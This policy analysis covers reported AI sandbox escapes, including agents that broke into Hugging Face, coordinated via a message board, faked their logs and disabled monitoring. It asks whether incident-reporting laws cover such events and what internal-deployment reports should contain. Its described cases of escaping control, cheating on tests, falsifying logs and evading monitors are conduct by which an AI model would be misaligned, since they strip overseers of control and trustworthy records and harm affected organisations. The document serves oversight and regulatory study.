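OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. The models were looking for material that would help them pass the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

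About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board where they could coordinate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

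KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July. It connected this to Hugging Face the next day, told the company, and published a first account on 21 July. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to realise that its own models were probably responsible. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help during such a delay.

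Other companies then disclosed their own cases. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Journalists, not OpenAI, revealed that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

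Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the events, and that some came only after independent researchers had found the problem. KQED asked in July how often companies had chosen not to disclose that a model in development had escaped. A working incident rule would let a government answer that question, at least in private.

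### Testing the attack against California's definition

California requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

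1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

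*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, applied this list to the attack soon after OpenAI's first account. The first and third kinds of incident require an injury. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. The second kind requires harm from a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face's losses were far below that.

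Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet the remaining definition, deception, but were uncertain because it would have to satisfy every part of that definition.

In July they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might only have been using every means available to solve the task. The case for deception grew stronger in August, when, according to Mission Local, a METR investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A company relies on those logs to monitor its agents, so faking them seems to clearly fit the law's definition. OpenAI could reply that the agents meant only to satisfy an automated test and not to mislead the company, but the definition refers to techniques rather than motives.

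The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that gets around the developer's controls. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to find out whether models could exploit software flaws inside the sandbox. KQED also describes an April test in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from its sealed environment and then get in touch. The exclusion would probably cover that escape, since the researcher had asked for it, but it is less clear that it would cover the model then finding its own way to the wider internet.

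The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions. If every such improvement counted, the condition would mean very little.

There is also a reasonable argument that the attack did meet the law's test. An incident has to *demonstrate* an increased risk, but it doesn't have to do much damage itself. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes models that carry out cyberattacks without human oversight or evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around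 technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It would be awkward for a company to say this in public while telling the state that the attack had demonstrated no material increase in risk.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local's account doesn't give his reasons. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, when there was much less public evidence of deception. Based on what is known now, I think OpenAI should have treated the attack as reportable, but a court could easily disagree about the catastrophic risk.

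At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that when the legislature passed the law, none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for reporting an incident. The rule fitted the first real case badly partly because legislators wrote it before any such events had happened.

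The definition has odd results. Suppose an internal model escapes and hacks a bank, causing $900 million in damage. If nobody is hurt and the model deceives no one, its developer has nothing to report, because the damage is below $1 billion. If the model also faked its logs, the developer might have to report the incident.

In October, OpenAI announced that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This case is closer to the definition in that the agents were at work and not under evaluation, so the exclusion wouldn't apply. Whether OpenAI had to report it would again depend on deception and catastrophic risk. An agent that openly switches off a monitor because the monitor is slowing it down hasn't necessarily deceived anyone.

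None of the four kinds of incident clearly covers a person misusing a model. If an executive told a model to hide a project from the company's security staff, the model would be deceiving some employees on another's orders. The company could argue that the model hadn't deceived "the frontier developer".

### What a report would have said, and when

Even if OpenAI had filed a report, California would have learned little from it. The form would have required OpenAI to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and to say whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The state probably learned as much from OpenAI's first public account as it would have from the form. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a form leaves unanswered, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice,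 and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

OpenAI had seen similar incidents. Its technical report describes several occasions on which staff noticed that agents were getting around restrictions. If each had been reportable, the deadlines would have fallen as follows, under California's 15-day limit and under the 48-hour limit that state advisers proposed in November:

| When OpenAI noticed | What it noticed | Report due within 15 days | Report due within 48 hours |
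|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 10 June | 28 May |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation | 12 July | 29 June |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken over an internal software service, which turned out to be agents | 20 July | 7 July |
| 20 July | The probable link to the attack on Hugging Face | 4 August | 22 July |

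The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Under a 15-day reporting limit, the state would have received only a report on the events of May before then. Under a 48-hour limit, it would have received three reports, the last on the day OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations.

Cal OES couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests, and it couldn't have known that Hugging Face would be the target. But a reporting duty can affect what happens inside a company. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise that the message board was significant. If the law had covered these events, someone senior would have had to decide whether to report them, and might have asked what else the agents were doing. This is speculative, since a company can treat reporting as routine paperwork,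 but OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the same doubts will arise there once their laws take effect in January. A shorter reporting deadline in either state doesn't help with an incident that falls outside the definition. New York's deadline is 72 hours, Infobae reported when the state opened its registration portal. If the attack had happened a year later and counted as reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell New York by 23 July.

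New York has a better chance than the other two of correcting this without new legislation, because DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act, may consider additional reporting requirements. DIGIT could ask large developers to report any escape from a test environment that affects another organisation, whether or not the model deceived anyone.

The RAISE Act as Hochul first signed it in December 2025 would have been more useful here than the version that replaced it. Its safety incidents included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer could still have disputed the increase in risk, but nobody would have had to prove deception. California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that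 he believes SB 1047 would also have covered the attack.

In the EU, the incident duty was already in force in July. Article 55 of the AI Act makes reports due "without undue delay", and Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
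- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack doesn't fit this list very well. The theft of private code could count as serious harm to property, but Hugging Face reported limited damage.

The Code of Practice fits much better because it explicitly names cyberattacks. Under Measure 9.3 of its safety chapter, a signatory sends an initial report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. On 20 July, OpenAI, a signatory, linked its models to the attack, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

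It is unclear whether European law covers a research model that OpenAI never put on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have had a duty to report that model's part in the attack, and could hardly have done so without mentioning the research model. If neither model was on the market, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The Commission official who said that the Act applies when a model escapes and affects the EU market would presumably reject that argument.

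Europe's reporting duty did produce incident reports, which Virkkunen mentioned in November. She didn't say which incidents they covered, so it's unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face was one of them. The Commission couldn't have fined a company for missing a reporting deadline in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

### What the attorney general found out

OpenAI had filed no mandatory report that anyone in California has mentioned, so the state had to use its ordinary investigative powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. CBS News reports that the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents involving the company. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had already notified the affected organisations.

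The investigation seems to have produced the best available estimate of how often OpenAI's tests went wrong. In his 16 November lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK, or roughly a third of the total if both numbers are right.

No court has tested these allegations, and not all of the 80 losses of control were successful attacks. In one case Bonta cites, from 20 September, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nobody stopped the run for another two hours. The incident appears to have hurt nobody, but it shows a weakness in the company's controls that a regulator would want to know about.

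Bonta is still missing much of what he asked for. His office says OpenAI hasn't answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. On 16 September OpenAI had published its own framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That threshold is lower than the one in any of the state laws, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

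According to news coverage, the suit is based on consumer protection and public nuisance law. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models and of endangering public safety. The coverage mentions no claim that OpenAI failed to report an incident under SB 53. Such a claim would have been hard to bring after Cal OES told legislators that the attack was below the threshold.

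### Should more incidents count?

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit is reasonable, because AI companies face ordinary hacking attempts, and an emergency office that receives hundreds of trivial reports could overlook a serious one.

Models also often misbehave in tests. METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a rule covered every attempt to get around a restriction and counted each agent separately, the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face could have generated more than a thousand reports. Small developers would bear this burden too, because California's incident duty has no revenue threshold. A strict rule might also discourage companies from looking for problems, since the company with the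 best monitoring would have the most to report.

These objections are much stronger against a badly written rule than against a lower threshold. A regulator could count one escape from one evaluation as a single incident, however many agents took part. If OpenAI had reported all 80 or so incidents in Bonta's complaint on California's short form, one official spending an hour on each would have needed about two weeks. Other developers would add to the total, but the state could probably afford to hire a few more officials.

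Arnold and Llerena propose a wide definition of an incident for short reports and a narrow one for detailed, expensive reports. They would include unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, even if nobody has been harmed. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but incidents without either could also require one. An agency could adjust the list, because some kinds of incident will become less informative after regulators have seen a few. Companies could combine less serious incidents in periodic reports, possibly without names, which would reduce the penalty for finding more incidents by looking carefully.

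They are less enthusiastic about very short deadlines. They think companies could report many incidents more slowly, including ones like the attack on Hugging Face, so that staff can concentrate on fixing the problem. OpenAI's own timeline suggests that waiting is risky, because the agents moved from an internal software service to another company's servers within days. Their alternative, a simple notice at first and the details after the company has resolved the incident, would avoid most of this risk, because it takes very little time to tell an agency that agents have reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated.

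Their most convincing point is that a developer has to know too much before it can decide whether to report. Under the present definition, staff must first establish that a model deceived the company and that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This would often take a long investigation, and a government wants incident reports partly so that it can begin one. A 15-day deadline counted from 20 July would have passed more than three weeks before the evidence that OpenAI's agents had faked their logs became public. A high threshold based on deaths has a related problem, because the government would hardly need a report to find out that an AI system had killed more than 50 people.

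### Proposals to widen the rules

OpenAI asked California for stricter rules on 21 August, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice if a model hacked into a system or read confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules for the whole development process.

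Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rules like these could protect OpenAI from competitors, because small developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules in 2025. Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway. His objection applies more to continuous monitoring, which OpenAI says takes substantial engineering work and computing power, than to filling in a form with four questions. But a company can only report incidents it notices, so a wider reporting duty would probably require some monitoring.

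On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. One task was to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to what companies must report, according to CalMatters. The order also revived two ideas from SB 1047, outside evaluators and an emergency "kill switch".

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from the California Government Operations Agency, which consulted Cal OES and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It also recommends letting the state order a company to shut down a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious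 risk of losing control. The company could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. After each order, Cal OES would have to investigate and update its safety guidance.

Combining the two powers would make incident reports much more useful, because under the present law Cal OES must review a report but can do little except pass it on. Combining them would also give companies a stronger reason to dispute whether an incident was reportable, since a report could lead to a shutdown.

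The recommendations also cover *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models design their own successors without human input. Random Lengths News, which appears to reproduce the governor's announcement, describes a proposed power to cap the development and use of this process. To enforce a cap, officials would need to know how much of a company's AI research its models were doing. Incident reports wouldn't include this, because a model that designs its successor as instructed hasn't caused an incident. The advisers separately proposed that companies disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development, which would supply part of this information and give the state some idea of how companies use their best models when nothing has gone wrong.

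None of this is binding without legislation. Newsom suggested in September that he might call a special session, and state legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, CalMatters reports. Wiener won't be writing them, because voters elected him to Congress in November. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

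## What would a useful report on internal deployment contain, and who publishes one?

Incident reports cover only what goes wrong, and the filings that cover ordinary use have no fixed contents. The three state laws don't define the internal-use summary, and Measure 7.1 of the EU Code requires only a description of how a company uses its model. Charnock and colleagues wrote fifteen questions that a developer could answer in any of these filings or in a separate public document.

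### Fifteen questions about internal models

| Heading | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How its internal models relate to the ones it sells; their scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research; the share of internal inference that runs on them; where their abilities differ from those of public models |
| **Usage** | The kinds of task they do; how long they run without human steering; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how |
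| **Safety mitigations** | The safeguards in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| **Governance** | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

The answers with numbers in them would tell a regulator the most, since a company can describe almost any practice in reassuring words.

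*Inference* is the computation a model performs when someone uses it, rather than during training. If internally deployed models take a growing share of a company's inference, AI is probably doing more of its research. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging this share over the month before publication. But they count a model as internally deployed even if customers can use it too, so the share could stay at 100% even if every researcher switched from a public model to an unreleased one. A more useful report would give the share of the company's total inference that serves its own staff, and how much of that runs on models nobody outside the company can use.

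The question about steering is whether models usually run without it for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Errors have more time to spread unnoticed in a long run. But a report of the usual length can omit the runs that matter most, because a company whose typical run lasts ten minutes may have a few that last a week.

The training pipeline is the code and data that produce the next model, so a mistake or sabotage there can pass into every later model. The share of changes that people review can fall without anyone deciding to review less. If a company's engineers can review 300 changes a day and AI raises the daily number of changes from 400 to 2,000, the reviewed share drops from 75% to 15%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues also ask how the company reviews changes,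 because the share alone would count a quick glance the same as a careful audit.

They want reports to give the approximate number of employees who can use each internal model, their seniority, and any tiers of access. This would help outsiders judge the risk from insiders and how few people control the most powerful systems.

Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not answer all fifteen questions, so they picked four that they think offer a lot of benefit for little burden. These cover the behaviours a company monitors, how its internal models differ from public ones, its safeguards, and human review of the training pipeline. Officials reading a short report on those four topics would learn a good deal about the models and very little about the people using them.

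### Measuring the automation of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the use of internal models to build better models. Companies already publish relevant benchmark scores, but benchmarks mostly test software engineering on tidy, self-contained tasks. Anthropic likewise concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies.

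Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Many are meant to track the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it by producing more work than they can check.

They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, and suggest four metrics to start with:

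- how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions
- how often AI systems try to subvert the company's research, and how seriously
- how the company divides its computing power among research activities
- the *capital share*, which is spending on computing as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development

A company would measure AI's role in its major decisions, such as launching a large training run or releasing a model, by surveying staff each time it made one. Staff would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged, and what oversight they had given it. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate the AI's role to protect their reputations.

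Subversion includes sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. Attempts count even if the company stops them, so this metric would capture many events far below the state laws' threshold for a critical safety incident. A low count could mean that the models behave well or that the company's monitoring is poor.

The capital share is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. A company that spends $4 billion of its research budget on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If computing rises to $9 billion the next year and the rest stays the same, the share rises to 90%. The increase could mean that AI has taken over work the company would otherwise have hired people to do, or just that the company paid for a bigger training run. The number of researchers is also hard to interpret, because people can become more valuable as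 AI improves, until AI can do the whole job.

For this reason, Chan and colleagues want companies to combine metrics. For example, if AI takes part in more major decisions while defects in AI-generated work become more common, the two changes together are more worrying than either alone.

Deciding what to do with the numbers is the harder problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that Chan and colleagues give no clear threshold for excessive automation. Anthropic and OpenAI both report metrics of this kind, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits. The cap on recursive self-improvement that California's advisers proposed in November would need such a level.

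### Which models a report covers, and when it is due

A good list of questions is of little use if the company can argue that its model isn't covered or if the answers arrive too late. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules as they stood in January 2026.

The first is unclear scope, as in the EU's disputed exemptions for research. A clearer example in the paper is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill defines deployment as giving someone access to a model outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to one that never leaves the company.

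The second gap is that companies assess a model at one point and then keep changing it, or split it into several versions that develop separately. The EU Code requires an updated Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, but the company decides which changes are material. Fifty small changes may each look unimportant but together produce a much more capable system.

Kwon and Casper call the third gap information asymmetry. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know that the company had a model worth asking about, and they often couldn't learn that without the power to request information. New York's registration requirement partly solves this by identifying the companies, though not their internal models.

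Kwon and Casper set out possible remedies without endorsing any. One is to base the duty to report on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues similarly cover any model that performs privileged tasks. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the company's own description of the tasks. A rule could instead require developers to report once an internal model has used a set amount of computation. That would be easier to check, but it could cover a harmless model that answers a lot of emails and miss a dangerous one that runs rarely.

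Charnock and colleagues propose that a company report whenever it significantly changes how it uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days. They leave "significant" for others to define, but mention a proposal by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Under it, a company would file an update when something undermines its published argument that a model is safe, and the length of the update would depend on how much the risk had grown. Charnock and colleagues would also have the company file an update for any new privileged use, even if it thinks its safety argument still holds.

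Stix and colleagues recommend earlier reporting, with a company writing a system card before it deploys a model internally and sharing it with relevant government agencies and with staff cleared to see it. An agency would then have had the card for Claude Mythos Preview before 24 February 2026, when wide internal use began. Under Charnock and colleagues' rule, the start of that use would presumably have been a significant change, so a report would have been due at about that date. A 90-day schedule starting the same day would not have required a report until 25 May, almost seven weeks after Anthropic published the system card.

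An early card can describe only what the company plans to do with a model, so an agency would also need later reports. Stix and colleagues' other recommendations would give companies more to report. They suggest that each company set up tiered access to its internal models, possibly with security clearances, and create a team to supervise internal deployment and a board to oversee it. They also want companies to test for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, before internal use begins, and to draw up emergency plans with governments. They address these recommendations to companies, and suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for transparency.

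### What disclosure costs, and who should see the details

Disclosure could give away trade secrets and make rivals hurry. A detailed account of a company's monitoring could also help a thief or a misaligned model avoid detection.

Some drawbacks of reporting are less obvious. If a company must disclose every weakness it finds, it may look less carefully. A company that reads about a competitor's poor practices might use them to justify its own. Charnock and colleagues also accept that companies could treat their fifteen questions as the most they need to disclose.

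They answer most of these worries by proposing two versions of the report. The public would get a short summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators such as METR would get the details through the secure channels that auditors already use. A company could also delay publishing sensitive facts, or give a percentage where the raw number would reveal too much. They consider it fairly safe to publish how a company trains a model to behave well, but would keep confidential how its monitors work.

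Even when a report is confidential, the regulator will read about a company's bad practices. Charnock and colleagues list this among the remaining risks to developers, but for the public it is a large part of the reason to have reports.

Three of these four papers recommend a design, while Kwon and Casper only compare options. None of the four measures what happens when companies adopt such ideas. Charnock and colleagues offer only indirect evidence. They cite a 2005 study finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. They also describe how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. His work is good evidence for letting outsiders examine a company's systems, but a written report gives them much less access than he had. Charnock and colleagues also don't estimate what reporting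 would cost, though they expect most of the expense to come from setting it up.

### A sample report

Tallowmere is an invented company that sells a model called T4 and is using a newer one, T5, to build T6. Its report for January to March 2027 answers eight of the questions, with the inference figures given in the more useful form:

| Subject | Public summary | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|
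| **Models in internal use** | T4 and a newer model | T4; T5, since 18 January; a helpful-only version of T5, since 2 February |
| **Difference from public models** | The newer model is better at long software tasks | T5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert 30 hours; for T4 the figure is 12 hours |
| **Inference** | About a third serves our own staff | 32% serves staff, up from 18% last quarter; T5 performs 70% of that |
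| **Tasks** | Coding, experiments and training data | T5 wrote 85% of the changes to T6's training pipeline and 40% of its training data |
| **Time without human steering** | Usually under an hour | Median 40 minutes; one run in 100 lasts over 20 hours; the longest lasted six days |
| **Review of pipeline changes** | Engineers review all important changes | Of 4,000 changes, engineers read 1,500, only another AI model checked 2,100, and nobody checked 400 |
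| **Tests of monitoring** | We test our monitoring regularly | Staff told T5 to attempt sabotage 100 times, and the monitors caught 83 attempts |
| **Access** | Most technical staff | 1,150 people can use T5; 24 can use the helpful-only version; nine can change the monitoring settings |

The public summary is accurate but reveals almost nothing beyond the fact that Tallowmere has an unreleased model and uses it for research. A reader would have no particular reason to worry.

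An official with the confidential report would see that 22% of all the company's inference (70% of 32%) runs on a model that customers can't use. The official would also see that "all important changes" means 1,500 out of 4,000. That may be reasonable, since many software changes are trivial, but the official would then need to ask who decides which changes are important. If T5 sorts them, the company relies on the model to choose which of its own work people check.

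The sabotage test gives a rough idea of how much could get past the monitors. If they have an 83% chance of catching each attempt, and T5 makes five, the chance that they miss at least one is:

1 − 0.83^5 ≈ 0.61, or 61%

This assumes the attempts are independent. A model that found a blind spot and kept using it would do better than this, while a company that caught the first attempt would probably switch the model off. The test also doesn't show whether T5 would attempt sabotage without being told to. Even so, 400 unchecked changes in three months would give an official good reason to ask for a follow-up.

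The report is weakest on people, because it gives the number who can change the monitoring settings but not their names or what anyone has told T5 to do. Tallowmere has still answered properly, because Charnock and colleagues ask only for approximate numbers, levels of seniority and kinds of task.

### What developers publish voluntarily

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published parts of such a report. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic released figures about its internal use of AI, which it plans to update regularly. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August,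 up from less than 1% in February. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI contribution.

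Anthropic therefore used its own models to rate its models' work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged this risk and the lack of a standard method. Outside experts could check the ratings with fairly little effort by grading a random sample themselves. A sample of 400 tasks would give a margin of error of about four percentage points either way on a figure of 26%. The rise since February is much larger than that, so it is probably real unless the graders are badly biased or the method has changed since then.

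The other figures concern monitoring. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 20,000 in total. A second system looked at agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People saw about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. These numbers give a regulator a good sense of scale, but they don't show how many harmful actions both systems missed.

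Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6% of its research computing in one week of July, and about 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. According to Business Today, Anthropic called these estimates conservative. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

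Anthropic's risk reports make an argument about safety that outsiders can dispute. The February 2026 report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low. METR (2026), which also saw non-public material, reviewed the section making this argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. METR pointed out that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys, and thought the argument overlooked the chance that research could speed up a lot before AI could do all of it. The section did not apply to Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic's staff had been using for ten weeks when METR published its review on 8 May. Anthropic had covered that model's risks in a separate document.

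In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Charnock and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure that seems to conflict with this, a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. Both could be right, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the slower parts to set the pace. If AI made 60% of the work four times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the overall gain would be:

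1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.8 times

A useful report would give both the productivity figure and the overall speed of AI progress. The productivity figure shows how much of the work the models are doing, but on its own it would make progress look faster than it is.

OpenAI's September figures, which include how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths and how often people have to step in, cover some of the same topics. The company has also described how it monitors its internal coding agents and how employees can raise concerns. Its July account of pausing internal access to a long-running model describes a real problem and how the company responded. Charnock and colleagues ask companies how they plan to respond to worrying behaviour, but an account of an actual response is better evidence than a plan. However, OpenAI decided whether to publish this account and what to include in it.

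Chan and colleagues note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, says AI generates 50% of Google's new code. Stix and colleagues put the share at a little over a quarter in 2024. These percentages don't show which model wrote the code, what the code was for or whether anyone read it.

Kwon and Casper quote a social media post in which Elon Musk wrote that xAI's model Grok would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to choose what to show users. Charnock and colleagues' questions might not cover this use, because recommending posts isn't AI research or core infrastructure, even though it could influence what a very large number of people read.

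Google and Meta also took part in METR's four-company exercise in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. This probably came closer to the confidential half of Tallowmere's report than anything the companies publish themselves. The companies couldn't veto the public report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it thought the information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also avoided comparing the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Any company could withdraw without announcement until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether others dropped out.

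## Would any report show who directs the most capable systems, and to what ends?

METR's four-company exercise examined whether AI agents might start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge. This is a question about *safety*, meaning whether a system does what its developer intends. A system's *direction* is who gives it instructions and what they want it to do. Evidence of safety doesn't show direction, since a perfectly reliable model may belong to someone who plans to rig an election. Most reporting rules, and most proposals for better ones, are about safety.

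### Why an obedient system makes direction more important

When developers make their models more reliable, they reduce the danger of accidents but also make the models more useful to everyone, including people with bad intentions.

An obedient system also reduces the need for accomplices. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do the work instead. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and an accountant told to hide a payment can call a journalist, but an AI system that does whatever its user says will do neither. Stix and colleagues make a similar point about companies, where abuse usually requires employees' help and leaves a paper trail.

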